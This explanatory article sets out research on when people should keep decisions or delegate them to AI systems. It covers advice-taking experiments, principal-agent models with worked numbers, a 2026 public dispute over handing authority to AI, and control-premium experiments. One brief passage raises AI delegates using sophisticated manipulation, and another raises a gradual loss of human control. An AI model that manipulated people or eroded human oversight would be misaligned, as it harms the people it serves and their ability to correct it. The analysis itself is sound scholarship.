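# How people delegate decisions to AI systems that know more than they do

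## What it means to keep or hand over a decision

People who have to make a decision can often pass it to someone better informed, as a patient does with a surgeon or an investor with a fund manager. Increasingly, the better-informed party is an AI system. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study when people keep decisions or hand them to such systems, and what they lose by each choice. Their work combines older research on delegation between people with newer research on how people respond to algorithms (fixed procedures that turn data into an answer) and, more recently, to language models.

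In a simple example, a person sorts 100 insurance claims into honest and fraudulent and earns 1 dollar for each correct answer. On average, the person gets 70 right and an AI system gets 85 right. A person who keeps every decision therefore earns 70 dollars on average, 15 less than by handing them all over.

Handing over every claim isn't necessarily best, though. Suppose that of the 15 claims the AI gets wrong, the person would get 10 right. If she could pick out those 15 claims and keep only them, she would earn 85 + 10 = 95 dollars. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that people can observe complementarity only after the decisions are made, once the right answers are known.

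The gain depends entirely on which claims she keeps. If she keeps 15 at random, she can expect 10.50 dollars from those and 72.25 dollars from the other 85. The total of 82.75 dollars is less than she could expect if she kept none.

However, it can be enough for her to know where she herself is reliable, even if she doesn't know where the AI fails. Say she is right in 38 of the 40 claims she feels sure about and in 32 of the other 60, which is little better than chance. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time in both groups, she should keep the 40 and hand over the 60, for 38 + 51 = 89 dollars. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) states the general rule that people should follow the AI whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy, and otherwise keep their answer. The rule assumes calibration, meaning that someone who feels 95 percent sure is right 95 percent of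 the time.

That assumption is demanding. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which people and AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI chose which cases to pass to the people. When people chose which cases to pass to the AI, they struggled because they could not tell which ones were hard for them. For someone who cannot tell, handing over all 100 claims may be the best available policy.

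Whether a person and an AI can decide better together than either would alone also depends on how good the AI is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models people who make imperfect use of an AI's output. In this model, such complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help people before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range of AI ability between those two points narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's. Above that range, bypassing the person gives better results.

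### Four arrangements

The *principal* is the person who starts with the *decision right*, or authority, which is the right to make the choice that takes effect. The *delegate* is the person or AI system she can hand this right to. *Delegation* means handing it over, so that the delegate's choice takes effect without her approval. *Advice* is a recommendation or prediction that she may follow or ignore while keeping the decision right. An *override* is a choice by the principal that departs from the AI's recommendation.

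These terms give four common arrangements. The principal can decide alone. She can decide with advice, so that nothing happens until she chooses. She can delegate with a right to override, so that the AI's choice takes effect unless she steps in. Or she can delegate fully and give up the right to step in. Advice and delegation with a right to override are easy to confuse because both let the principal decide any case she cares about. They differ in what happens when she does nothing, so she still has to make all 100 choices about the 100 claims if the AI only advises her, but may make none if she delegates with a right to override.

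In everyday speech, people also use "delegating" to mean handing over work. An AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers) might gather the documents for a claim, draft the letter and then wait for a signature. It has done nearly all the work but holds no decision right over the claim. People seem to care about this difference. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

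In theory, taking advice never does worse than full delegation, because the principal can always follow the advice, and sometimes it does better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about rain, restated here in dollars. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. The delegate will forecast either 60 or 40 percent but is badly underconfident, since rain always follows a forecast of 60 and never follows a forecast of 40. A ticket pays 1 dollar if it rains. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the principal can expect to gain nothing by deciding alone, while the delegate would buy only when rain is coming and earn her 25 cents on average. If it costs 90 cents, the delegate would turn it down even with a forecast of 60 percent. A principal who saw that forecast and knew that rain always follows it would buy the ticket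 and make 10 cents.

So the case for delegation must rest instead on the principal's time or on her mistakes in using advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, note that people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. A right to override can lead to similar mistakes. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person 66 percent of the time, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. But they were less likely to adjust it when it was among the least accurate, and having the option made the results less accurate.

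### What "knows more" can mean

A delegate may have better data, as when an AI has read a claimant's whole file and a person has read only one page. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) lists such differences in information among the reasons people and machine-learning systems can complement each other. *What Makes An Expert* (Stelnicki, 2025), the registered plan of an experiment with human delegates, distinguishes having more data from having more informative data. The task is to guess the colour of a ball from a jar. In some versions the delegate has seen more balls than the principal, and in others the same number but more informative ones.

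A delegate may also make better use of the same data than the principal does. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Later research, as *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) recounts, has shown that even the simplest linear models (weighted sums of a few facts) are more accurate than individual experts. The models have the advantage because they weight the facts consistently, and a patient principal could check the arithmetic.

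The hardest case is when the principal cannot check whether the AI's answer is right, perhaps because the reasoning is beyond her or because the outcome will not be known for years. She has only a track record to go on, and the figure of 85 in 100 is reliable only to the extent that the new claims resemble the old ones. Herrmann and colleagues describe the trust she would need to hand over *every* decision in this position, using a condition from Dorst and colleagues called total trust. Under this condition, whenever the principal learns that the delegate expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. A principal who shares the delegate's values should be willing to delegate any decision if and only if she trusts it in this way. Herrmann and colleagues think that people are rarely in a position to do so. Handing over one kind of decision,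 such as familiar insurance claims, requires much less trust.

Even a delegate that knows more than the principal may be biased, meaning that it would systematically choose differently from what the principal would want given the same facts. The principal also usually knows something that the delegate does not. Fügener (2019) observes in *Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* that people cannot fully put their own rules of judgement into words, which makes those rules hard for an algorithm to imitate even from many examples. For instance, a claims handler may be right that a letter is suspicious without being able to say why.

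### How experiments measure willingness to delegate

The most direct measure is a paid choice between forecasters, in which the participant decides whose answers will determine her pay. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, one option was "Use only the statistical model's estimated rank to determine my bonus." For some participants the alternative was their own estimate, and for others it was another participant's. Someone who prefers her own estimate to the model's may distrust models, or she may just think highly of herself, and only the comparison with another person can distinguish these explanations.

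Experimenters can measure how strongly someone wants to keep a decision by asking how accurate another person would have to be before she would hand it over, which a yes-or-no question doesn't show. In Stelnicki's design, the participant works down a list of possible accuracies, from 0 to 100 percent, and marks the row at which she would rather have the other person's answers count than her own. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time, and who cares only about winning the bonus, should switch at 70 or 71. If she holds out for 80, she is demanding about 10 points of extra accuracy. Stelnicki tells some participants their true score and has others rely on their own estimate. A person who wrongly believes that she is right 88 percent of the time will turn down an 85 percent delegate even if she doesn't especially value control, and telling her the true score should change her mind. The measure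 is limited for high scorers, since a participant who scores 90 can demand at most 10 points more.

The same idea works with money in place of accuracy. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, vary what participants earn for ceding control to an algorithm to find the amount at which they hand it over. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, ask what people will pay for advice on stock prices. Participants offered the most for an algorithm's forecasts, which were no better than the alternatives, and overpaid.

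Much of the literature measures something milder, the *weight on advice*. The participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. The measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a participant guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 160, and revises her guess to 146. She has moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight on advice is 30 percent. Ignoring the advice would give 0 percent and adopting it would give 100. Logg and colleagues put the usual figure at 30 to 35 percent, although a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer would generally do best to average the two estimates, which gives 50. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) calls weight on advice the most common measure of advice taking. It needs numerical estimates,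 so it doesn't fit a choice between "honest" and "fraudulent". The participant also keeps the right to decide throughout, and a person who gives an algorithm's advice plenty of weight may still refuse to let the algorithm decide.

### Delegating too little or too much

*Under-delegation* is keeping a decision that would have turned out better, on average, if the delegate had made it, as when the person in the opening example keeps all 100 claims. *Over-delegation* is handing over a decision that would have turned out better, on average, if the principal had made it. If the AI had been right about only 60 of the claims, handing them all over would have cost her 10 dollars.

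Both terms describe results and don't imply blame. A principal who has never seen the AI's record may sensibly under-delegate. She may also have reasons that her score on the task doesn't reflect. *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes a worker whose evaluator can see how often she relies on the AI and marks her down for it. If the penalty is equivalent to 10 percentage points of accuracy and the AI is right 85 percent of the time, she will keep every case in which she is between 75 and 85 percent confident. Keeping those cases lowers her accuracy, but it isn't a mistake given how the evaluator treats her.

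*Algorithm aversion* is choosing a human judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is known or shown to do better. The term comes from a 2015 study of forecasters who had watched an algorithm make errors, though Logg and colleagues complain that later authors often cite the study as proof of a general distrust. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, trace the aversion to several sources. People may want to decide for themselves, object morally to machines making judgements, believe that human experts have knowledge no algorithm has, fail to see why algorithms do well, or forgive a person's errors more readily than an algorithm's. The wish to decide for oneself differs from the others because it is an equally strong reason not to delegate to a person. Refusing an AI therefore shows aversion to algorithms in particular only if the principal would have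 accepted an equally good person.

*Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency, to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Logg and colleagues introduced the term after showing participants identical advice with different labels. In their first experiment, the average weight on advice was 45 percent when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 30 percent when it was attributed to other people.

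Neither tendency describes behaviour in general, according to Irlenbusch's review of experiments published mostly between 2020 and 2026. Its main conclusion is that people rely on AI selectively. In one study, managers made hiring decisions themselves instead of delegating them to a more efficient algorithm, because they overrated their own skill at recruitment. Investors in another cared more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm produced them. In a third, participants were more likely to follow bad advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, and earned less as a result. Time pressure made people more willing to rely on an algorithm, apparently because it lowered their confidence in their own forecasts. Irlenbusch would judge reliance by whether it fits what the system can do, and warns against treating every refusal as a bias, since some people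 object to machine judgement on principle. The review covers only a selection of studies, and Irlenbusch treats them as evidence about causes and conditions, not as estimates of average behaviour.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found a small aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the domain and with what the researchers called the system. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) reviews more than 160 studies and offers an explanation for the variation. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Their preference therefore depends on what they believe about the AI's ability, which they can overestimate or underestimate.

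## When handing over a decision pays: a model with numbers

Advice is never worse than delegation if the delegate honestly reports everything it knows. But a human expert whose goals differ from the principal's has a reason to distort the report, and economists use a simple model to work out what the principal should do. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the problem to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work.

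Suppose a principal at an insurance company must decide what share of a claim to pay. The right share is a number from 0 to 1, and before anyone looks into the claim, every number is equally likely. The principal's loss is the square of her error, so paying 0.2 too much is four times as bad for her as paying 0.1 too much. An adjuster knows the right share but has a bias b, meaning he would like to pay b more than that, perhaps because he has to face the claimants. For now, assume the principal knows b.

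If she decides alone, her best choice is to pay half. Her errors are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The average square of a number spread evenly between 0 and a is a²/3, so her expected loss is 0.5²/3 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

If she hands the decision to the adjuster, he pays b too much every time and she loses b². Delegating is therefore better for her if b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.289. An adjuster who overpays by 0.25, for example, still does better than she would by guessing.

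### Advice from someone who wants something else

The principal could instead ask the adjuster for the right share and then decide herself. Say his bias is 0.1. If she believed whatever he reported, he would add 0.1 to the truth. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure he gives.

Some information still gets through. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour given the other's, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two ranges, which we can call "low" and "high". Let x be the boundary between them. On hearing "low" the principal pays the middle of the lower range, x/2, and on hearing "high" she pays the middle of the upper range, (1 +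 x)/2. When the right share is exactly x, the adjuster must be indifferent between the two messages, so the payment he wants, x + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two payments on offer:

x + 0.1 = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 0.3.

So she pays 0.15 when he says "low" and 0.65 when he says "high". If the boundary were at 0.5, he would also say "high" for shares slightly below it, because he wants to pay more, and she could no longer take "high" to mean a share above 0.5.

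If she guesses the middle of a range of width w, her average loss is w²/12. The right share falls in the lower range 30 percent of the time and in the upper range 70 percent of the time, so her average loss overall is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031. That is much better than deciding alone, but her loss under full delegation to the same adjuster is only 0.1² = 0.010. His advice leaves out most of the detail he knows, whereas his decisions use all of it and are off by a small, constant amount.

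Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for his advice and decide herself, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

### Putting a ceiling on the delegate

She can do better than full delegation by letting the adjuster choose any payment up to a ceiling. According to Ball and Gao, the best ceiling is the payment she would choose herself if she knew only that he wanted to pay more than the ceiling. An adjuster with a bias of 0.1 wants to exceed a ceiling of c whenever the right share is above c − 0.1. Those shares average (c − 0.1 + 1)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 0.9.

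In the 80 percent of cases where the right share is at most 0.8, he pays 0.1 too much and she loses 0.01. In the other 20 percent, he pays 0.9, the middle of the remaining range, and she loses 0.2²/12 = 0.0033 on average. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087.

The saving is small here but grows with the bias. The same steps give these expected losses for other adjusters, with the best ceiling always at 1 − b:

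| Bias | Deciding alone | Strategic advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.3, his advice is worthless and full delegation is worse than guessing. Delegation with a ceiling of 0.7 still makes her loss a third smaller than guessing would. This advantage disappears only at a bias of 0.5, because the best ceiling is then the payment she would have chosen without him.

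Courts limit juries in a similar way, as *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) points out. Jurors may be so keen to reach a verdict that they convict on a lesser charge when the evidence for the serious one is unclear. Judges therefore tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. In the paper's version of the model, where the truth can take only a few values, the best set of permitted choices leaves out the highest ones and also some in the middle, so that the delegate can't settle on a compromise.

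The model also assumes that the adjuster already knows the right share. Ball and Gao show that if he has to work to learn it, the principal may want to forbid the payment he would choose uninformed, because this makes staying uninformed worse for him. Under some conditions she even prefers an adjuster with a small bias to one with none.

### Keeping a veto

Many principals delegate a decision but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is surprising, since she would use the veto only when refusing looked better to her.

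The insurance example shows how keeping a veto can leave the principal worse off. Suppose the adjuster, again with a bias of 0.1, proposes a payment, and the principal can either accept it or pay half. When the right share is 0.6, he would like to pay 0.7. But if she were willing to accept 0.7, he would also propose it whenever the right share was between 0.5 and 0.6, and in those cases she would rather pay half. So she refuses 0.7, and in equilibrium he proposes 0.9 whenever the right share is between 0.6 and 0.8. She accepts, because half would be no better on average. When the right share is between 0.4 and 0.6 she pays half, and in all other cases he gets the payment he wants. Her expected loss is about 0.015, 50% more than if she had given up the veto.

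The principal would do even worse if she could override the delegate with any payment she liked. If he chose 0.6, she would work out that the right share was 0.5 and pay that instead. He would foresee this, so his choices would become strategic advice, which has a loss of 0.031. Anesi and Seidmann say delegation is equivalent to asking for advice after *committing* to what one will do with each answer. The principal gains from delegation because she has bound herself not to use what the delegate's choice reveals.

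Dessein's result depends on what happens after a refusal. In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov proves that a principal who can choose the default in advance can use a veto to reach any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives. In the insurance example, the right default is 0.9. She then accepts any lower proposal, because 0.9 would be further from the right share, and refuses any higher one. The result is the same as with the ceiling, a loss of 0.0087.

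The nature of the conflict matters too. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto is better than delegation, whatever the size of the conflict, if it deters the agent from proposing poor projects that he would carry out under delegation, and if such projects are likely enough. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, reach a similar conclusion for agents who want the same thing whatever the facts are, provided that the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo.

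### When the bias is unknown

A principal often doesn't know what her delegate wants. Suppose the adjuster is either unbiased or has a bias of 0.5, and let p be the chance that he is biased. If she delegates fully, she loses nothing when he is unbiased and 0.25 when he is biased, so her expected loss is 0.25p. This is less than the 1/12 she would lose by deciding herself as long as p is below one third. She should therefore delegate fully even if there is a 30 percent chance that the adjuster is biased and will overpay by half the claim every time.

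Now suppose the bad case is a bias of 5, meaning the adjuster would add five times the claim to the right payment, and nothing stops him. The loss in the bad case is then 25, as much as the loss from 300 decisions made by guessing, so she does better by delegating only if the chance of the bad case is below 1 in 300.

She could look for a more reliable delegate. If she cut the chance of the bad case from 10 percent to 1 percent, her expected loss from full delegation would fall from 2.5 to 0.25, which is still three times the loss from guessing. Or she could keep the 10 percent delegate and impose the ceiling of 0.9. In the bad case he would then always pay 0.9, and her average loss would be 0.243. In the good case the ceiling would occasionally stop him from paying the right share, and her average loss would be 0.0003. Her expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.243 + 0.9 × 0.0003, or about 0.025.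 That is a hundredth of her expected loss with the same delegate and no ceiling, and a tenth of her expected loss with the more reliable one.

With the ceiling in place, she can tolerate a 34 percent chance of the bad case, and it no longer matters whether the bias in that case is 5 or 5,000. Lowering the ceiling to 0.76 would reduce the expected loss slightly further, to 0.019. So when the worst case is bad enough, limiting what a delegate can do helps more than greatly improving its average quality. She does need to know in advance which actions to rule out. That is easy for an insurer, who never needs to pay more than the claim, but a ceiling doesn't protect against a delegate who would pay far too little.

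### Every decision or one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They point out that the classic models assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. They instead let the principal be uncertain about the delegate's accuracy, its value alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach (the range of decisions and options open to it).

The paper's examples involve two people, Alice and Bob, and boxes with money in them. The results here are in average dollars, which are easier to follow than the paper's scores. In one example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 dollars, each equally likely, and Alice must decide whether to open it. If she decides alone, she always opens it, because it holds 2 dollars on average. Bob learns one of the amounts that the box does *not* hold. If he wanted what she wants, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 dollars. But his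 own payoff from opening is hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens a box that he should leave shut or leaves one shut that he should open. Letting him decide therefore earns her only 1.92 dollars, less than the 2 she gets alone, so she should keep the decision.

In another example the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice wouldn't open it at all. Bob again learns one amount that the box doesn't hold, but he weighs every gain or loss by its square root, so a loss of 400 dollars counts for only four times as much as a gain of 25. A delegate with his information and Alice's values would earn her 29 dollars on average. Bob earns her 23, so she should delegate despite the difference in values if he charges less than that. (The paper has him charge 50 dollars and still recommends delegating, but in plain dollars this fee would leave her worse off.)

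A difference in reach alone can determine whether Alice should delegate to Bob. Suppose Alice can open any of three boxes, and Bob can open those and two others that always pay. If they have the same information and values, and each faces one of the available boxes at random, she earns 0.67 dollars on average and he earns 1.90. Greater reach can also do harm. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI might have options people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never have faced. The insurer's ceiling limits reach in this sense.

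In each of these cases, the principal hands over one kind of decision. To hand over *every* decision to a delegate whose values may differ from hers, she needs more than total trust, as Herrmann and colleagues prove. Whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the delegate must prefer that action too.

The insurance model shows why the condition is so strict. The adjuster with a bias of 0.1 is an excellent delegate when he can choose from the whole range of payments. But if a claim allows only two payments, 0.9 and 1, he will choose 1 whenever the right share is above 0.85. The average right share in those cases is 0.925, which is closer to 0.9 than to 1, so the principal would do better to pay 0.9 every time without consulting him. The same problem arises with any positive bias b if he chooses between 1 − b and 1. The set of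 all possible decisions therefore always includes some where even a slight disagreement makes delegation worse than deciding alone. Such cases do little harm if she delegates only ordinary claims, but they are enough to make her refuse to delegate everything.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides maximise expected utility, meaning that they assign probabilities to outcomes and choose the option with the highest average value to them. They concede that this rarely holds, and that neural networks may have preferences that are circular or change with the context. They defend the assumption by arguing that if universal delegation is hard to justify with a transparent and rational delegate, it can only be harder with an opaque one.

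That defence works for the negative result, because a delegate whose preferences run in circles is bound to choose differently from a consistent principal in some decision. It is weaker for the encouraging result about single kinds of decision. The test for such a case needs only a record of which options the delegate accepts, so it doesn't strictly depend on how the delegate reasons. But the principal has to predict how the delegate will choose in future cases. If an adjuster's bias is always 0.1, she can learn from a few old claims what to expect from new ones. If an AI's bias varies with the wording or setting of a case, its record on one set of claims may be a poor guide to the next. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal can learn by trial when to delegate, and in their simulations of repeated choices between deciding and delegating, the principal does settle on the better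 option. They add that learning by trial becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about delegating on a much larger scale. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with driverless cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show the cars are safer.

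Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Rivals objected, with Alexandr Wang of Meta writing that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future.

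Amodei answered the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task. In the full post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026), he calls handing over governance "a terrible idea" but has mixed views on handing over tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. For example, he would limit AI's freedom to build its own successors and might slow some uses to protect jobs. He also accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support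 for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writings and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders.

Amodei's distinction is similar to the one Herrmann and colleagues draw. Driving is one kind of decision, with a measurable record and a limited set of actions. Governing a society involves decisions that nobody can list in advance, so handing it to AI is much closer to universal delegation. Evidence that AI drives well does little to support letting it govern.

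Critics worry partly that delegating individual decisions will end in a wider loss of control. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, argues in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that wise decisions at every step can still add up to an outcome nobody wants. If human managers only slow a company down, competition gives them a strong reason to step aside, and if this happens everywhere, people lose control of the economy. The models above don't cover this risk, because they treat each decision separately and assume that the principal will still hold the decision right next time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), doubts that any of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. He thinks the only plan that avoids one without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

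Both sides also value keeping the right to decide, apart from the quality of the decisions, and the loss function leaves this out. In the insurance model, the principal should always delegate to an informed adjuster with no bias. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes limits on superintelligence even if it is perfectly aligned, because it might still be beyond human control. In his post, Amodei likewise refuses to trade self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats or machines made better decisions.

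### A delegate with no reason to distort its advice

The principal had reason to delegate to the adjuster only because he distorts his report, knowing how she will use it. An AI need not do this. A model trained to estimate the right share from past claims gives the same estimate whether she plans to follow it or correct it. If she finds that its estimates are always 0.1 too high, she can subtract 0.1 without causing later estimates to rise. Her loss is then zero, which is lower than it would be if she delegated to the adjuster under any ceiling.

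*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) reaches the same conclusion. In its model, the principal sees an algorithm's prediction and can either act on it or pass the case to a human worker, who has private information but different preferences. With a prediction that always revealed the truth, the principal would never delegate.

When the prediction is imperfect, delegation helps only if the worker's information could change the decision and the delegator would agree with him either way. Suppose she would investigate a report of child neglect if it is more than 50 percent likely to be true, but the worker would investigate only above 70 percent. The algorithm puts the chance at 60 percent. If the worker's information will move it to either 40 or 80, she should pass him the case, because they would agree on both. If it will move it only to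 45 or 65, he will never investigate, so she should act on the prediction herself and investigate. A rule that a human must decide every case can therefore produce worse decisions than the algorithm alone.

An AI's recommendation, unlike its prediction, also reflects a view of what is worth pursuing. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared versions of an open model before and after its developer trained it to follow certain values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and it ranked the interests of the people affected differently. A company that buys such a system takes on priorities that the vendor set, which it can't fully see and can't renegotiate. The company can correct for such a bias only if it can measure it.

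When the AI gives an honest prediction, though, the principal's only losses from keeping the decision are her time and the error from using the prediction badly. Suppose the AI knows the right share exactly and she starts from her own guess of one half. If she gives its answer a weight of 30 percent, about what Logg and colleagues report as usual for advice, 70 percent of her original error remains. Her expected loss is 0.7² × 1/12 = 0.041, about four times what she would lose by handing the decision to the biased adjuster.

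## Principals who paid to keep authority over another person

The principal in the insurance model delegates whenever that lowers her expected loss, but in experiments many people keep a decision even though, by their own estimates, they would earn more by handing it to another person. Economists call the expected gain these people give up the *control premium*. The delegates in these experiments are people, so the results show how reluctant people are to delegate when no AI is involved.

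### A model in which authority changes how hard people work

The best-known of these experiments uses a model that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1997. A principal and an agent must choose one project from many that look alike. One project is best for the principal and another is best for the agent, though each would rather have the other's favourite than no project. Neither knows at first what any project is worth, unlike the insurance adjuster, who already knows the right share. Each has a better chance of learning what every project is worth if they make more effort. Whoever holds authority chooses the project, and the other can only recommend one.

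If the principal has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite and ignores the agent's recommendation. If she has learned nothing, she does best to accept it. The agent's effort therefore benefits him only when she has learned nothing. Delegation makes him work harder because nobody can then overrule him. The principal can work less, but she more often ends up with his favourite project instead of hers. She should delegate if the two projects are worth nearly the same to her.

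### One round of the experiment

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012, *The Lure of Authority*) turned the model into a card game and ran it with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In the main version, each principal played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen agent. The players see 36 cards. One is face up and pays both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, a red one pays the principal the most, a blue one pays the agent the most, and the other 33 pay nothing. Picking a face-down card at random would earn the principal about 2 points on average, so a player who doesn't know which face-down card is which should take the 10.

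In one treatment, the red card pays the principal 40 points and the agent 20, and the blue card pays her 35 and him 40. The principal first decides whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the agent, and she can't take it back. Each player then privately chooses an effort from 0 to 100, which is that player's percentage chance of seeing all the cards. The cost rises with the square of the effort, so an effort of 20 costs 1 point, 40 costs 4 and 100 costs 25. Finally, the player without authority recommends a card, and the other player chooses one.

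Suppose the principal hands over the choice and makes an effort of 25, the agent makes an effort of 55, and both see the cards. The principal recommends the red card, but the agent overrules her and takes the blue one. She earns 35 points minus 1.6 for her effort, and he earns 40 minus 7.6 for his. If he had seen nothing, he would have followed her advice, and she would have earned 40 points minus the same 1.6.

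Write E for the principal's chance of seeing the cards and e for the agent's. Her expected earnings are

keeping authority: 10 + 30E + 25(1 − E)e − 25E²

delegating: 10 + 25e + 30(1 − e)E − 25E²

Compared with the face-up card, the red card is worth 30 more points to her and the blue card 25 more. If only she sees the cards, she gets the red one, and if only he does, she gets the blue one. If they both see the cards, she gets the red one if she kept authority and the blue one if she delegated.

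In equilibrium, a principal who keeps authority makes an effort of 45 and her agent makes an effort of 35, which earns her 23.3 points on average. If she delegates, she makes an effort of 25, he makes an effort of 55, and she earns 25.6. She gets slightly worse cards, which lowers her earnings by 1.2 points, but she spends 3.5 fewer points on effort. The agent also gains, earning 20.1 points instead of 17.2.

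### How often principals delegated

Fehr and colleagues varied what each player earned from the other's favourite card. These were the results:

| Principal's points from the blue card | Agent's points from the red card | Better choice for the principal | Rounds in which principals delegated | Principal's average earnings, keeping | Principal's average earnings, delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
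| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

When the blue card was worth only 20 points to the principals, they usually kept authority, as they should have. When it was worth 35, they should have delegated every time, but they did so in only 302 of 790 rounds (38 percent). Those who delegated earned 30 to 45 percent more than those who didn't. In the last treatment, where both players gained from delegation, 40 percent of principals never delegated.

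Fehr and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating. Principals delegated slightly more often as they gained experience, but the rate levelled off at about 56 percent in the second half.

Expecting agents to be lazy does not explain most of the principals' decisions to keep authority. Fehr and colleagues asked principals what effort they expected from agents in each case, and used the answers to calculate what each principal should have expected to earn by delegating. In the last treatment, principals would have expected to earn more by delegating and then choosing their own effort well in 92 percent of the rounds in which they kept authority. The figure was 68 percent in the treatment where each player's favourite card paid the other 35. Even if they had made no effort after delegating, they would have expected to do better in 75 and 47 percent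 of these rounds, respectively.

Principals did make one mistake that favoured keeping authority, which was to overestimate how hard agents would work without it. In the last treatment, they expected agents without authority to choose an average effort of 28, but those agents chose only 17. Agents with authority chose 65. Delegating therefore raised effort by much more than the model predicts, which is partly why it was so profitable.

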